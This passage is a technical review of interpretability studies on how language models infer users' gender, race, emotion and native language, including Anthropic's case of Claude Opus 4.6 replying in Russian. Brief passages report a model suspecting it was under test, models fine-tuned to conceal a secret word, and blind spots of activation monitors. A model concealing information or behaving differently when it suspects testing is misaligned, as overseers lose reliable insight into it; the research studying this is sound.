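The inference may also form at an earlier layer than the crossing depth. For example, the model might infer at the emoji's position, by layer 10, that the writer is probably a woman, then copy the result to later tokens at layer 16. A patch restricted to shared tokens would detect only the copying. Detecting the earlier step would require probing the emoji's position at each layer.

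Later layers can also undo a patch. Suppose the final token has received the information by layer 10 and the researcher overwrites that token's activation there. The emoji's activations are unchanged, so attention in layers 11 to 16 can copy the information to the final token again, and the patch seems to have had little effect. The crossing is then measured at a later layer than the one where the information first arrived.

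The two versions have identical activations up to the edit, so activations at their shared tokens can differ only after it. When the edit is an emoji at the end of the message, the only shared tokens after it belong to the template or a suffix. These pairs can't be used to test whether the cue would have affected activations at ordinary words later in a message. Rewriting a sentence to make its grammar more complex leaves few shared tokens to compare.

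### Removing a word, and restoring the estimate

Unlike minimal pairs, removing each word of a message in turn doesn't require someone to think of the cue in advance. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues removed a word from the user's input and measured its effect as the change in a probe's prediction. *do llms change their minds about their users and know it* used removal on messages such as "I like dinosaurs and eating candy", which its age probes classed as written by a child. Nouns associated with an age group drove the probes' predictions, but the post reports this only qualitatively, and the probes were read at the end of an elicitation suffix.

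Like patching, removing a word can miss evidence that a message gives twice, such as mentions of a husband and a pregnancy. It can also damage the sentence, and the minimal pairs show that untidy writing alone lowers the education estimate. Like editing a word, removing it identifies which word matters but not where in the message the model uses it.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces the route at the finer scale of individual neurons. In one example, a user says they like the gym and heavy weights, and the model has to fill in the "gender" field of a Wikipedia-style infobox. The resulting circuit includes a neuron in layer 0 that responds to tokens related to "gender", so part of the circuit processes the question about gender, which an ordinary conversation would not contain.

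The word-removal test is part of a larger analysis that Chen and colleagues presented at an ICML workshop in 2025. They tested whether the user model mediates between what people reveal and how a chatbot treats them, examining the step from text to activations separately from the step from activations to reply. For the first step, they showed that probes can predict the attributes of role-played users in several open models. Without further training, the gender probes also reached 89.5% on Reddit comments by real people who had reported their own gender. For the second, they steered the activations along the probe's direction while the models answered 120 requests. The replies changed in the same way as when the prompt stated the user's attributes.

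The Reddit result makes it less likely that the probes learned only the quirks of the models that wrote the training conversations. But some comments may state the writer's gender, and testing a text classifier on the same comments would show how much of the result the wording explains.

If a cue changes the estimate and changing the estimate changes the reply, the estimate plausibly mediates the cue's effect, but the cue could still affect the reply by some other route. To rule that out, a researcher has to keep the cue and restore the original estimate. *What gives you away* does this for a single message asking for advice on staying calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. The estimate for the original message was 0.88 male. Adding one emoji changed it to 0.90 female, and the reply dwelt more on anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the activations back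 towards male, the reply no longer mentioned anxiety.

The example is unusual because going from 0.88 male to 0.90 female takes a shift of 4.2 logits, almost seven times the average for an emoji. The steering also overshot, leaving the probe at 0.998 male, about 4.2 logits beyond the original reading. A push that large might suppress emotional language in general, especially since emoji also move the mood probe. Steering back to exactly 0.88, across many messages, would be a much better test.

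### What the token before the reply holds

Evidence that a cue reaches the last token before the reply does not show what else that token represents. At that token, the model has finished reading about one speaker and is about to write as another. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined this token in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

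They had the model write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed directions that also vary in neutral text, which left one direction for each emotion, such as "afraid" or "calm". Next, they wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a sensible reply. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. Each message ends with "What do you think?".

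The researchers compared the emotion readings at the full stop before that question with those at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The correlation was only 0.11, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Readings for "loving" rose at the colon in all eight cases. The colon also predicted the emotional content of the first 20 tokens of the reply better than the full stop did, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.59. (These three figures can barely hold for the same data. Given 0.11 and 0.87, the third cannot exceed about 0.59, and it would reach that only if the two positions together predicted the reply perfectly. The comparisons may therefore rest on different selections of readings.)

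Another experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues suggests that Sonnet may still represent the user's emotion when it answers. They generated dialogues, choosing each speaker's emotion independently, and fitted separate directions for each speaker's emotion on each speaker's turns. The model used one set of directions for whoever was speaking and another, nearly orthogonal set for the other party. The directions from the stories resemble those for the current speaker. At the colon, the current speaker is the assistant, so we would expect a low correlation even if the user's emotion were still readable along the other set. A monitor that used the same probe at the colon as on the user's words would then miss the user's emotion.

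A replication on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct found mostly similar results, except that the readings at the assistant's position correlated with the user's emotion at 0.63. This could mean that Llama separates the two speakers less cleanly, or that it plans replies that echo the user's feelings, in which case the two speakers' emotions would coincide. Eight messages are too few to tell which explanation is right, and a probe along the directions for the other speaker would help more than a larger sample.

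As with the demographic probes, simple word statistics explain part of what the emotion directions pick up. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the procedure with new stories and found that emotions can also be decoded from averages of static word vectors, even when the stories avoid naming the emotion. A static vector for a word is the same in every context. But static vectors cannot explain the low correlation in Sonnet, because the eight messages all continue with the same words after the full stop, so an average of word vectors would rank them almost identically at both positions.

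Sofroniew and colleagues also followed readings through a message, which few of the demographic studies do. In one pair of messages, a user's marriage has been going either "really hard" or "really good", followed by the same sentence about an anniversary party. In early layers, the readings differed mainly at "hard" and "good". In late layers, the difference continued through the shared sentence. It was strongest at "throwing", weak after that, and large again at the colon. In 16 other texts about two people with different emotions, a later reference such as "her" brought back the reading for that person's emotion. The researchers looked for a direction that showed a speaker's emotion at every token but found no convincing one. The model seems to retrieve an emotion from earlier tokens when it becomes relevant, so a weak reading at one token does not mean the information is lost.

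Unlike age or native language, however, emotion can change from one sentence to the next, so it is useful for a model to update its estimate constantly. At the colon, the model also prepares the assistant's tone, which competes with the user's emotion for the same directions. The assistant has no obvious age or level of education that would displace the user's in this way. The correlation of 0.11 is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe could read age, education or native language at the same token.

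## Names, jobs and writing style: what indirect cues leave behind

A first name can suggest the user's gender in a single token. Two studies reached apparently opposite results about names. Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti, in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, could read a name's suggested gender from a model's activations almost without error. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, found that name gender was hard to read and had no measurable effect on the replies, whereas writing style was easy to read and did affect them.

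### Probes trained on plain statements

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied four open models: Magistral (24 billion parameters), GPT-OSS (20 billion), Qwen3 (14 billion) and OLMo2 (1 billion). They wrote 2,500 messages in which users explicitly state their gender, race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor), and added 500 factual and coding questions that disclose nothing about the user. They probed the last token of each prompt.

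Each of the 2,500 messages also mentions someone who differs from the user, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." A probe that only detects whether "rich" or "poor" occurs can't classify this user, because both words appear. A text classifier that counts word pairs still can, because "I'm poor" is one of the pairs. The probes also did well on harder messages, such as one in which "a poor Black man" gives up his seat to the user, who is pregnant.

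The researchers then applied the same probes to messages that only hint at who the user is. To test names, they took the 50 most common first names for each gender and wrote 25 messages per name, such as "My name's Connor, nice to meet you". In Magistral, the probes reached an AUC of 0.989 for gender from first names and 0.984 for race from last names. The other three models showed the same pattern.

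This largely answers Garg's objection that probes may only count words. A word counter trained on "I'm a man" and "I'm a woman" has learned nothing about "Connor" and would score at chance, so the link between the name and the gender must come from the language model. But the probe may be detecting male names in general rather than a male user. Messages like "My brother's name is Connor" would test that, but the study reports none. The AUC would also be just as high if every name, including Amy, fell on the male side of the boundary, which is plausible because other probes default to male.

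Jobs gave similar results. Across 50 occupations, the rank correlation between the gender reading and the actual share of women was 0.866 in Qwen, 0.823 in GPT-OSS and 0.785 in Magistral. The class reading was less closely correlated with hourly wages, at 0.701 in GPT-OSS, 0.430 in Magistral and 0.396 in Qwen. Some messages include more than a job title, though. The nanny in one example is "preparing healthy meals and snacks for the children", which may suggest a woman even without the word "nanny".

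For preferences and possessions, the researchers compared the probes with a survey of Americans. In GPT-OSS, the probes ordered about 80% of item pairs as the respondents did for gender and race, and 68% for class. Agreement on class was high for vehicles (89%) but no better than chance for clothes (51%) and music (53%).

These associations probably come from the training text. In a sample of OLMo2's public training data, the gender of the people described in each job correlated at 0.795 with the model's gender reading for that job.

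In a further test, users stated their attributes in the first message and then talked about other things. Probes trained on first-turn activations still worked after five or more turns, with only slight decay. Attention must have carried the attribute forward to the later messages, although nobody had asked about it. Because users stated their attributes outright, it is unclear whether an inference from a name lasts as long.

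Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also steered the models while asking them to guess personal details about the user. Steering along the gender direction changed whether the models guessed Luna or Max as the user's first name. The race direction changed whether they placed the user's parents in France or Nigeria, and the class direction changed whether they placed the user in Manhattan or the South Bronx. So the models use these directions when answering questions about the user, but the tests don't show that the models use them when giving ordinary advice.

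### A name at the end of a letter request

Van Koevering and Field took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two styles. One style had more of the features that linguists have found more often in women's writing: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" instead of "I", and expressive adjectives. The other was more direct. In a second experiment, the researchers added "Sign off as [name]" to the end of each request, using ten common women's names and ten common men's names.

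They then trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 1,034 prompts in both styles and averaging the activations over all tokens. The style probe had an accuracy of 0.962 at layer 1 and peaked at 0.988 at layer 5. The name probe also peaked at layer 5, but at only 0.717, and mostly scored between 0.61 and 0.68 in later layers.

The replies followed the same pattern:

| Average per reply | Women's style, woman's name | Women's style, man's name | Men's style, woman's name | Men's style, man's name |
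| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email: school grade level | 9.56 | 9.60 | 9.93 | 9.92 |
| Email: words | 193 | 210 | 212 | 212 |
| Job application: school grade level | 13.35 | 13.21 | 13.72 | 13.73 |
| Job application: letters per word | 5.26 | 5.27 | 5.38 | 5.43 |

Style had a statistically significant effect on grade level and word length in both kinds of document. Replies to requests in the men's style were also more formal. The difference of about 0.4 school grades is small, although the paper calls the effects of style large. Names had no statistically significant effect on any measure. Emails requested in the women's style were 17 words shorter with a woman's name, but the experiment may have been too small to tell whether that was chance.

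These replies come from GPT-4, by the paper's convention, while the probes read Llama's activations. The paper concludes that the network encodes the name without using it, but this conclusion rests on comparing one model's activations with another model's behaviour.

The style score of 0.988 is also hard to interpret. It measures how well a probe distinguishes which rewriting instruction GPT-4 followed, not the gender of any user, and there is no text-only baseline. A simple word counter might do nearly as well, since the email requests averaged 9.0 hedges in one style and 3.3 in the other. The instructions for the women's style asked for more pronouns such as "she" and "her", and one rewritten request for a cover letter gained the phrase "her passion for the water". Three raters found the women's style less realistic, with an average rating of 3.35 out of 5, compared with 4.33 for the men's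 style.

### Why the name scores differ

| | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Van Koevering and Field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cue | Name in a short introduction | Sign-off name after a request |
| Activations | Last token | Average over all tokens |
| Training labels | Stated gender | Gender of the names themselves |
| Model | Four models, 1 to 24 billion parameters | Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters |
| Score for name gender | AUC of 0.989 (Magistral) | Accuracy of 0.717 |

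The two scores use different scales, but that explains little of the gap. Suppose the probe's scores for men's and women's names follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the averages lie d standard deviations apart. Then

accuracy = Φ(d / 2) and AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.989 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.95, still far above 0.717.

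Model size is not a convincing explanation either, because OLMo2 is smaller than Llama-3.2-3B and still shows the name effect. In *What gives you away*, a single emoji shifted the gender reading at the last token in Llama-3.2-3B, so that model can carry a very short cue to the end of a message.

Averaging is a more plausible cause. Because of the causal mask, a name can change activations only at its own position and later ones. In a ten-token introduction, that may be seven positions. In a 100-token request with the name at the end, it may be two. If k of n positions shift by an amount Δ, the average shifts by only (k/n)Δ. Averaging also reduces noise. If the noise at each position is independent and has standard deviation s, the signal-to-noise ratio of the average is

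(k / √n) · (Δ / s).

When a probe averages over n = 100 positions, a name that shifts two of them by Δ has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2 Δ/s, where s is the noise at each position. That is a fifth of the ratio at a single affected position. A style that shifts 50 positions by the same amount has a ratio of 5 Δ/s, so averaging makes the name harder to detect and the style easier. These figures assume that the noise is independent across positions. In practice, both ratios are lower because the topic of a message affects many of its tokens.

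*Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) derives a related upper limit on how much one input token can affect a reading taken from the average over all tokens or from the last token alone. For a token at the very end of the text, the limit for the average is 1/n of the limit for the last token, where n is the number of tokens. These limits do not predict how large the effect is in a trained model.

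Direct comparisons have found little difference between reading the last token and averaging over tokens, but the properties they tested don't depend on a single name. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 17 properties of text, such as academic tone and toxicity, mostly in passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The mean AUC was 0.764 for the last token and 0.770 for the average. Taking the highest value over all tokens should preserve a brief signal better, and it worked best on two of three tasks in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026). However, it requires a suitable probe. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted at the last token did not carry over to scoring every token, and taking the highest value gave worse results than reading the last token alone.

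There is also some reason to doubt that Van Koevering and Field's activations were averages. All their probes scored about 0.50, which is chance, at layer 0, which holds the token embeddings before any processing. An average of embeddings reflects which words a prompt contains, so a probe should easily have distinguished prompts with nine hedges from prompts with three. Chance scores would be expected if the probes read a single token that is the same in every prompt, such as the last template token. In that case, averaging cannot explain the weak name score.

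In a third study, *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) predicted the gender of 470 names from activations at the names' own tokens, where neither distance nor averaging over a long prompt can weaken the signal. Accuracy across four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters was only 66% to 77%, about the same as Van Koevering and Field's 72%. But An and colleagues had a harder task, because they included ambiguous names such as Dakota and tested the classifier on names it had not seen in training. Van Koevering and Field's low score is more surprising, because they used 20 common names that recurred in the training and test prompts, so their probe could have succeeded by memorizing them.

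The name's role in the request could be another reason. "My name's Connor" describes the user, while "Sign off as Connor" is an instruction for the last line of a letter. The model may do little with the name until it writes that line, and the person signing may not be the user.

The published data make model size and the choice of score unlikely explanations. But the name's placement, its role and the way the probes read it all changed together, so the data can't separate their effects. An experiment could put "My name's Connor" or "Sign off as Connor" at the start or end of the same letter requests, and read every version both at the last token and as an average.

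### Names and the reply

Names do affect some replies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put a first name in GPT-OSS's system prompt as a stored memory and asked the model to suggest a sport. It suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for women's names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for men's. The study used only five names per gender, so one or two unusual names could have a large influence on these results.

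In other tasks, the race or gender a name suggests makes almost no difference, even when the name comes at the start of the prompt. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, placed names before questions about health, pay and the law. The names changed the answers, but Black and White names changed them in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99, and the results for gender were similar. Van Koevering and Field's null result may therefore not be due to putting the name last. Asking for a sport suggestion may leave more room for gender stereotypes than asking a yes-or-no legal question.

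Whether a cue appears to have an effect also depends on what is measured. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, added statements such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to career questions and found that the reading level of the replies hardly varied with gender in three models. If even an outright statement of gender barely changes the reading level, the lack of change after a sign-off name is weak evidence that the model ignored the name.

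The same finding makes it less likely that writing style affects the reading level because the model infers the user's gender from it. If it did, stating the gender should also change the reading level. Tonneau and colleagues report a similar result for dialect. When asked for the user's race, OLMo-2 never answered "Black" for messages in African American English, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. OLMo-2's activations may have contained an inference about race that its answers didn't reveal, but the simpler explanation is that the model responded to the wording itself.

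Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiment on career advice has the same difficulty. They gave GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 200 pairs of jobs, each with one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female job, and asked the models to choose between them for a user. In one condition the user stated a gender, and in the other the system prompt mentioned the user's sport. GPT-5 refused over 98% of the requests that stated a gender, but answered when it had only the sport. According to the paper's text, it recommended the male job in 82.7% of cases with a male-associated sport and 62.5% with a female-associated one, a gap of 20 percentage points. The chart's caption, however, describes these figures as shares of stereotypical recommendations. That would mean 62.5% of the second group got the female job and only 37.5% got the male one, which makes the gap 45 points. For GPT-OSS with a stated gender, the figures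 are 68.1% and 61.8%, so the gap is 6 points going by the text and 30 going by the caption.

GPT-5's job advice depends on the user's sport, but not necessarily because the model infers the user's gender. It may recommend building work to a weightlifter because the work is heavy. The researchers could not read GPT-5's activations to check. In GPT-OSS, they could keep the sport in the prompt, steer the gender reading back to neutral and see whether the advice changes.

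### Why style has no single position

A name is a single piece of evidence with a definite place in the text. Style consists of many weak pieces, and some of them are absences. The hedge counts from Van Koevering and Field's emails show what this does to timing. Suppose that hedges occur at random and at a constant rate, on average 9.0 times per request in the women's style and 3.3 times in the men's. After a fraction f of a request that has contained h hedges so far, the log-odds in favour of the women's style are

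h · ln(9.0 / 3.3) − (9.0 − 3.3) · f ≈ 1.0h − 5.7f.

Each hedge adds 1.0, and each tenth of the request subtracts about 0.57, whatever it contains. Evidence for the direct style therefore builds up as the request continues without hedges, and a researcher couldn't trace it to any one word.

Under these assumptions, a program that only counts hedges would identify the style correctly 73% of the time after a quarter of the request, 80% after half, 85% after three quarters and 89% at the end. A study that requires 75% accuracy would place the inference soon after the first quarter, while one that requires 85% would place it at about the three-quarter mark. The difference comes from the threshold, not from any event in the model. Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline doesn't remove the problem, because the baseline's accuracy also rises gradually.

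Intervening on single words doesn't help much either, since removing one hedge of nine leaves most of the evidence in place. Van Koevering and Field instead patched whole layers, copying activations from the direct version of a request into the other version. The resulting change in the model's next-token predictions, by their measure, fell only slightly, from 6.6 at layer 0 to 5.4 at layer 22. Patching the earliest layers is close to swapping one prompt for the other, so it should have a large effect. The two versions also differ in wording and length, so their tokens don't line up and the result can't be traced to particular positions.

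The paper's steering results suggest that the style direction may not represent the user at all. Moderate steering towards the women's style made Llama itself hedge, with phrases such as "I'm not sure if", and stronger steering produced gibberish. A direction for "the user is a woman" would not obviously make the assistant sound uncertain. Because both probes peak at layer 5, the paper suggests that names and style share a mechanism, but one layer can hold many separate directions, and the paper describes the name and style directions as largely orthogonal.

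Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's gender probes could test this more directly because they were trained on stated gender, not style. Researchers could fit such probes at successive positions and run them on both versions of each request. If the readings for the two versions diverged as the hedges accumulated, this would be evidence that style changes the model's estimate of the user's gender. The most informative way to report the timing would be to plot the readings across the whole message.

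## Claude Opus 4.6 and the user it took for a Russian speaker: reading every token

Researchers at Anthropic made the same kind of plot for the user's native language. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the company's commercial models, sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. To find out why, the researchers took the activation at every token of several such conversations and had a second model describe each activation in words. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian by the sixth word of the user's message.

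Anthropic first reported the case in the system card for Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) later explained the method and traced the behaviour to a fault in the training data.

### Turning an activation into words

A linear probe can only test for an attribute that the researcher has already thought of. A natural language autoencoder needs no such list. It consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimizes the average squared error

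L = E ‖h − R(z)‖², with z sampled from V(h),

where V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. R learns by ordinary regression. V can't, because its output consists of separate words and no gradient passes through them. The researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, rewarding V for descriptions from which R rebuilds h accurately. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

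FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, and a replication on the open model Qwen, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, reached 0.70.

L does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so both models first train on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each token. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty during reinforcement learning then helps keep the descriptions readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign that the two models had developed a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

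The verbalizer receives one activation and none of the text. There is no elicitation suffix, and the verbalizer's prompt doesn't ask about the user. With a decoder trained on labelled questions about users, the question itself could influence the answer.

### Russian at the sixth word

In the message, a person describes drinking vodka in the middle of the night while their mother sleeps in the next room. They are in despair and worry about who would look after their mother. The message is entirely in English and doesn't mention Russia, but the model answered in Russian.

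"Vodka" is the thirteenth word. At the sixth word, "next", the verbalizer's description included "the text opens with Russian". At the tenth, "sitting", it included "signals a user message in broken English, likely translated from Russian". Both words come before "vodka", so the causal mask prevents "vodka" from influencing either description. The first six words mention only a mother asleep nearby, and few human readers would guess a native language from that.

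The verbalizer is a full language model, so it might have made the guess itself rather than found it in the activation. The researchers trained it from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and applied it to later ones. If the early snapshot had already learned from the faulty data, the verbalizer may have shared that snapshot's tendency to infer Russian from ordinary English. Using the verbalizer on later snapshots is probably fine in itself, since Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that autoencoders still work on lightly fine-tuned versions of their original model, with a noticeable loss of accuracy only for the largest model they tried.

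A second tool, a sparse autoencoder, makes this less likely. It breaks an activation down into a small number of directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. One feature, which makes the model more likely to produce words such as "Russia" and "Moscow", also became active at "next". A feature's value is little more than a weighted sum of the activation's components, so the autoencoder is much less able to introduce an inference that isn't in the activation. This makes the feature better evidence of when the inference formed than the description is.

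The researchers also replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian, so the reply didn't depend on the word "vodka". The swap can't confirm the early readings, because it leaves the activations before that word unchanged. The first six words may not have been enough to cause the reply, since the rest of the message was still there. Sending the model only the opening clause many times and counting the Russian replies would test that.

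It is also unclear whether the early signal concerned the user. The model may have represented the user's native language, but it may instead have represented that the text was translated from Russian or that the reply would be in Russian. The description at "sitting" mentions a translation, which is a property of the text. Researchers could test this by making the model reply in English and checking which country's crisis line it recommends. A Russian number would suggest that the model had inferred something about the user.

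### Five conversations in five languages

The researchers then examined five conversations, including this one, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. They ran the verbalizer on every token and searched the descriptions for references to languages. In all five, the descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the reply well before the model produced any text in it. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer wasn't naming languages at random. Randomly matching the five languages to the five conversations would have a 1 in 120 chance of getting them all right.

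The published plots smooth these counts over windows 5% as long as the conversation. In a conversation of 1,000 tokens, each point is a weighted average over about 50 tokens. This smoothing still shows a persistent signal but blurs when it begins, so the precise timing comes from the single message about vodka.

The model also switched language in all five conversations, so they can't show how well an early guess predicts a switch. For that, we would need to know how often the descriptions mention a foreign language when the model replies in English. Suppose the descriptions mention one early on in 2% of all English conversations, and the model switches language in 0.1%. Then even if an early guess preceded every switch, only one early guess in twenty would be followed by a switch.

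### Translated prompts, untranslated replies

The signal was persistent and began long before any plausible cue, so the researchers suspected a problem in the supervised fine-tuning data (the example conversations from which a model learns how to reply). They thought some examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found training data that matched this description.

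Such data could plausibly produce the behaviour. To predict the first word of the reply, the model has to infer which language the prompt was translated from, often using only small traces of the translation in the English. The training signal also reaches positions within the prompt, because the reply attends to them, so the model can learn to start guessing the language before the message ends. On the faulty examples, acting on this guess was correct, because the right continuation was in Russian or Korean.

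This makes the case a poor guide to how often models behave this way. Most training examples teach a chat model to reply in the language of the message, so a guess about the user's native language would normally have little influence on the language of the reply. The case is still an example of a guess that formed within a few words, lasted to the end of the message and very probably determined the language of the reply.

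The evidence supports only "very probably", because the researchers observed the early guess but did not remove it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a way to do so. They edit a description, run both versions through the reconstructor, and steer the model along the difference between the results. They tried this on a rhyming couplet in which Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". Editing the description at the end of the first line to refer to a mouse changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Changing "Russian" to "English" in the description at "next" would be a similar test. However, the reply might stay Russian just because many later tokens also carried the guess, so the edit should cover those too.

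### False details and missing mentions

The claim that "the text opens with Russian" is literally false, because the message opens in English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the verbalizer's claims about the input text, a substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly the same throughout training even as reconstruction improved. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

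Claims about the general theme of a text are more often true than claims about details, and claims that recur across the last ten tokens are more often true than those that appear once. Anthropic's researchers look for themes and try to confirm them by other methods, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary for general readers. By this standard, "Russian" deserves more trust than "broken English" because it recurred throughout the conversation and matched a separate feature.

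Still, ten descriptions that mention Russian are weaker evidence than ten independent observations, because neighbouring activations share information through attention and the same verbalizer describes them all. A biased verbalizer would repeat its mistake. The check also covered only claims about the input text, and there is no known right answer against which to check claims about what the model has inferred.

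Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good description either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which the descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did. A description can therefore identify an activation without containing the information a researcher wants.

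A description that doesn't mention an attribute is only weak evidence that the model hasn't inferred it. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. If the user's gender accounts for 1% of the variance, leaving it out lowers the FVE by no more than about 0.01, so training does little to reward the verbalizer for mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and even then the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion.

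*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often descriptions mention information that is available. In twelve models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, the descriptions contained the word at only 14% to 27% of token positions. If mentions occurred independently at those rates, the first would come, on average, at the fourth to seventh token at which the information was available. The Russian signal may therefore have begun before "next", but not much before, since only five words precede it.

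### Gender, occupation and native language

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their method on five tasks with known answers. One task measured whether the descriptions reveal user traits that the context implies, such as gender or occupation. They ran the tasks on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and plotted the scores against FVE. Performance improved during training for all three models. The Opus autoencoder did best on four of the five tasks, although it had the lowest FVE. Some gains were small, and on a classification task the Opus autoencoder's score rose only from 83% to 86%.

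The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tasks. The curves therefore show that the descriptions become more informative with training, but not that the activations reveal more about a user than the words do.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared activations and words more directly, using attributes that included native language. They used 849 English essays whose writers had one of nine first languages, and 901 blog posts by writers in three age groups, after removing texts that stated or directly implied the answer. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B for the writer's native language or age, using 32 wordings of each request. Qwen received either the text or descriptions of its own activations at a few random positions in it. For almost every wording, it answered more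 accurately from the descriptions.

Qwen's activations seem to contain information about writers that is missing from its direct answers about the same text. This makes the Russian case look less peculiar, because it suggests that a model can detect traces of a writer's native language without being trained on faulty data like Opus 4.6's. But testing random positions can't show where in an essay those traces become readable.

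Some of the advantage may also come from the verbalizer, which first trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and may have learned from them how to recognize, say, a Korean writer's English. Qwen had many chances to find a clue, because it received 40 descriptions per essay, eight for each of five positions. The clues were in the essays' wording, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with the descriptions.

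The results for age were less encouraging. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, and changes to the autoencoder's design did not help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that Qwen's activations may contain little information about age. Age was also harder for Opus 4.8 to infer from the text than native language, which fits this explanation.

### The cost of reading every token

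The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every position in a 50-token message takes about 25,000 tokens of output, and a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. A linear probe needs only one weighted sum per position. Training the verbalizer also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

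Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation needed by averaging the activations over a window of tokens and describing the average. As with names and writing style, averaging favours information spread over many tokens. Models with a secret word revealed it mainly at the start of the assistant's turn, so wider windows made it harder to recover. When Qwen had made up a fact, signs of this appeared throughout the made-up passage, and averaging helped until the window became longer than the passage.

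If a guess about the user's native language persists through a whole message, it should still be detectable after averaging across tokens. But in the message about vodka, a 16-token window could cover both "next" and "vodka", and the description would no longer show that the Russian signal appeared before "vodka".

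## A fact in the system prompt, read from the user's later words

In the message about vodka, the words that the verbalizer described may have contained traces of Russian. A cleaner test puts the evidence about the user in one part of the prompt and reads the model's activations from another. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a non-profit that develops tools for understanding AI systems, ran such a test in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. In their main dataset, SynthSys, a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) reveals a fact about the user. The user then asks a question that doesn't mention the fact, and the researchers read only the activations at the tokens of the user's message.

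### Exercise a few times a month

One system prompt is "You're conversing with someone who fits in exercise a few times each month." The user asks, "How many calories should I be eating per day?" A second model, the decoder, receives the activations from the question and has to report how often the user exercises.

Someone who trains every day could ask the same question. If only the system prompt changes, any difference in the activation at "calories" must come from the system prompt through attention. So if the decoder can distinguish the monthly exerciser from the daily one, the model has carried information about exercise forward to the user's words.

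This answers one version of the objection that probes only detect wording, because no word in the question reveals the answer. It doesn't show that the model inferred anything, because the system prompt states the fact. A text-only baseline given the same prefix would score close to 100%, so the decoder would have almost no room to beat it.

It is also unclear whether the activation at "calories" represents that this user exercises monthly, or only some information about the phrase "a few times each month", from which the decoder infers the answer. The distinction matters more when the system prompt is indirect. For example, one prompt for female users describes the user as a mother of two, and the decoder, rather than the model, could be inferring "female" from "mother".

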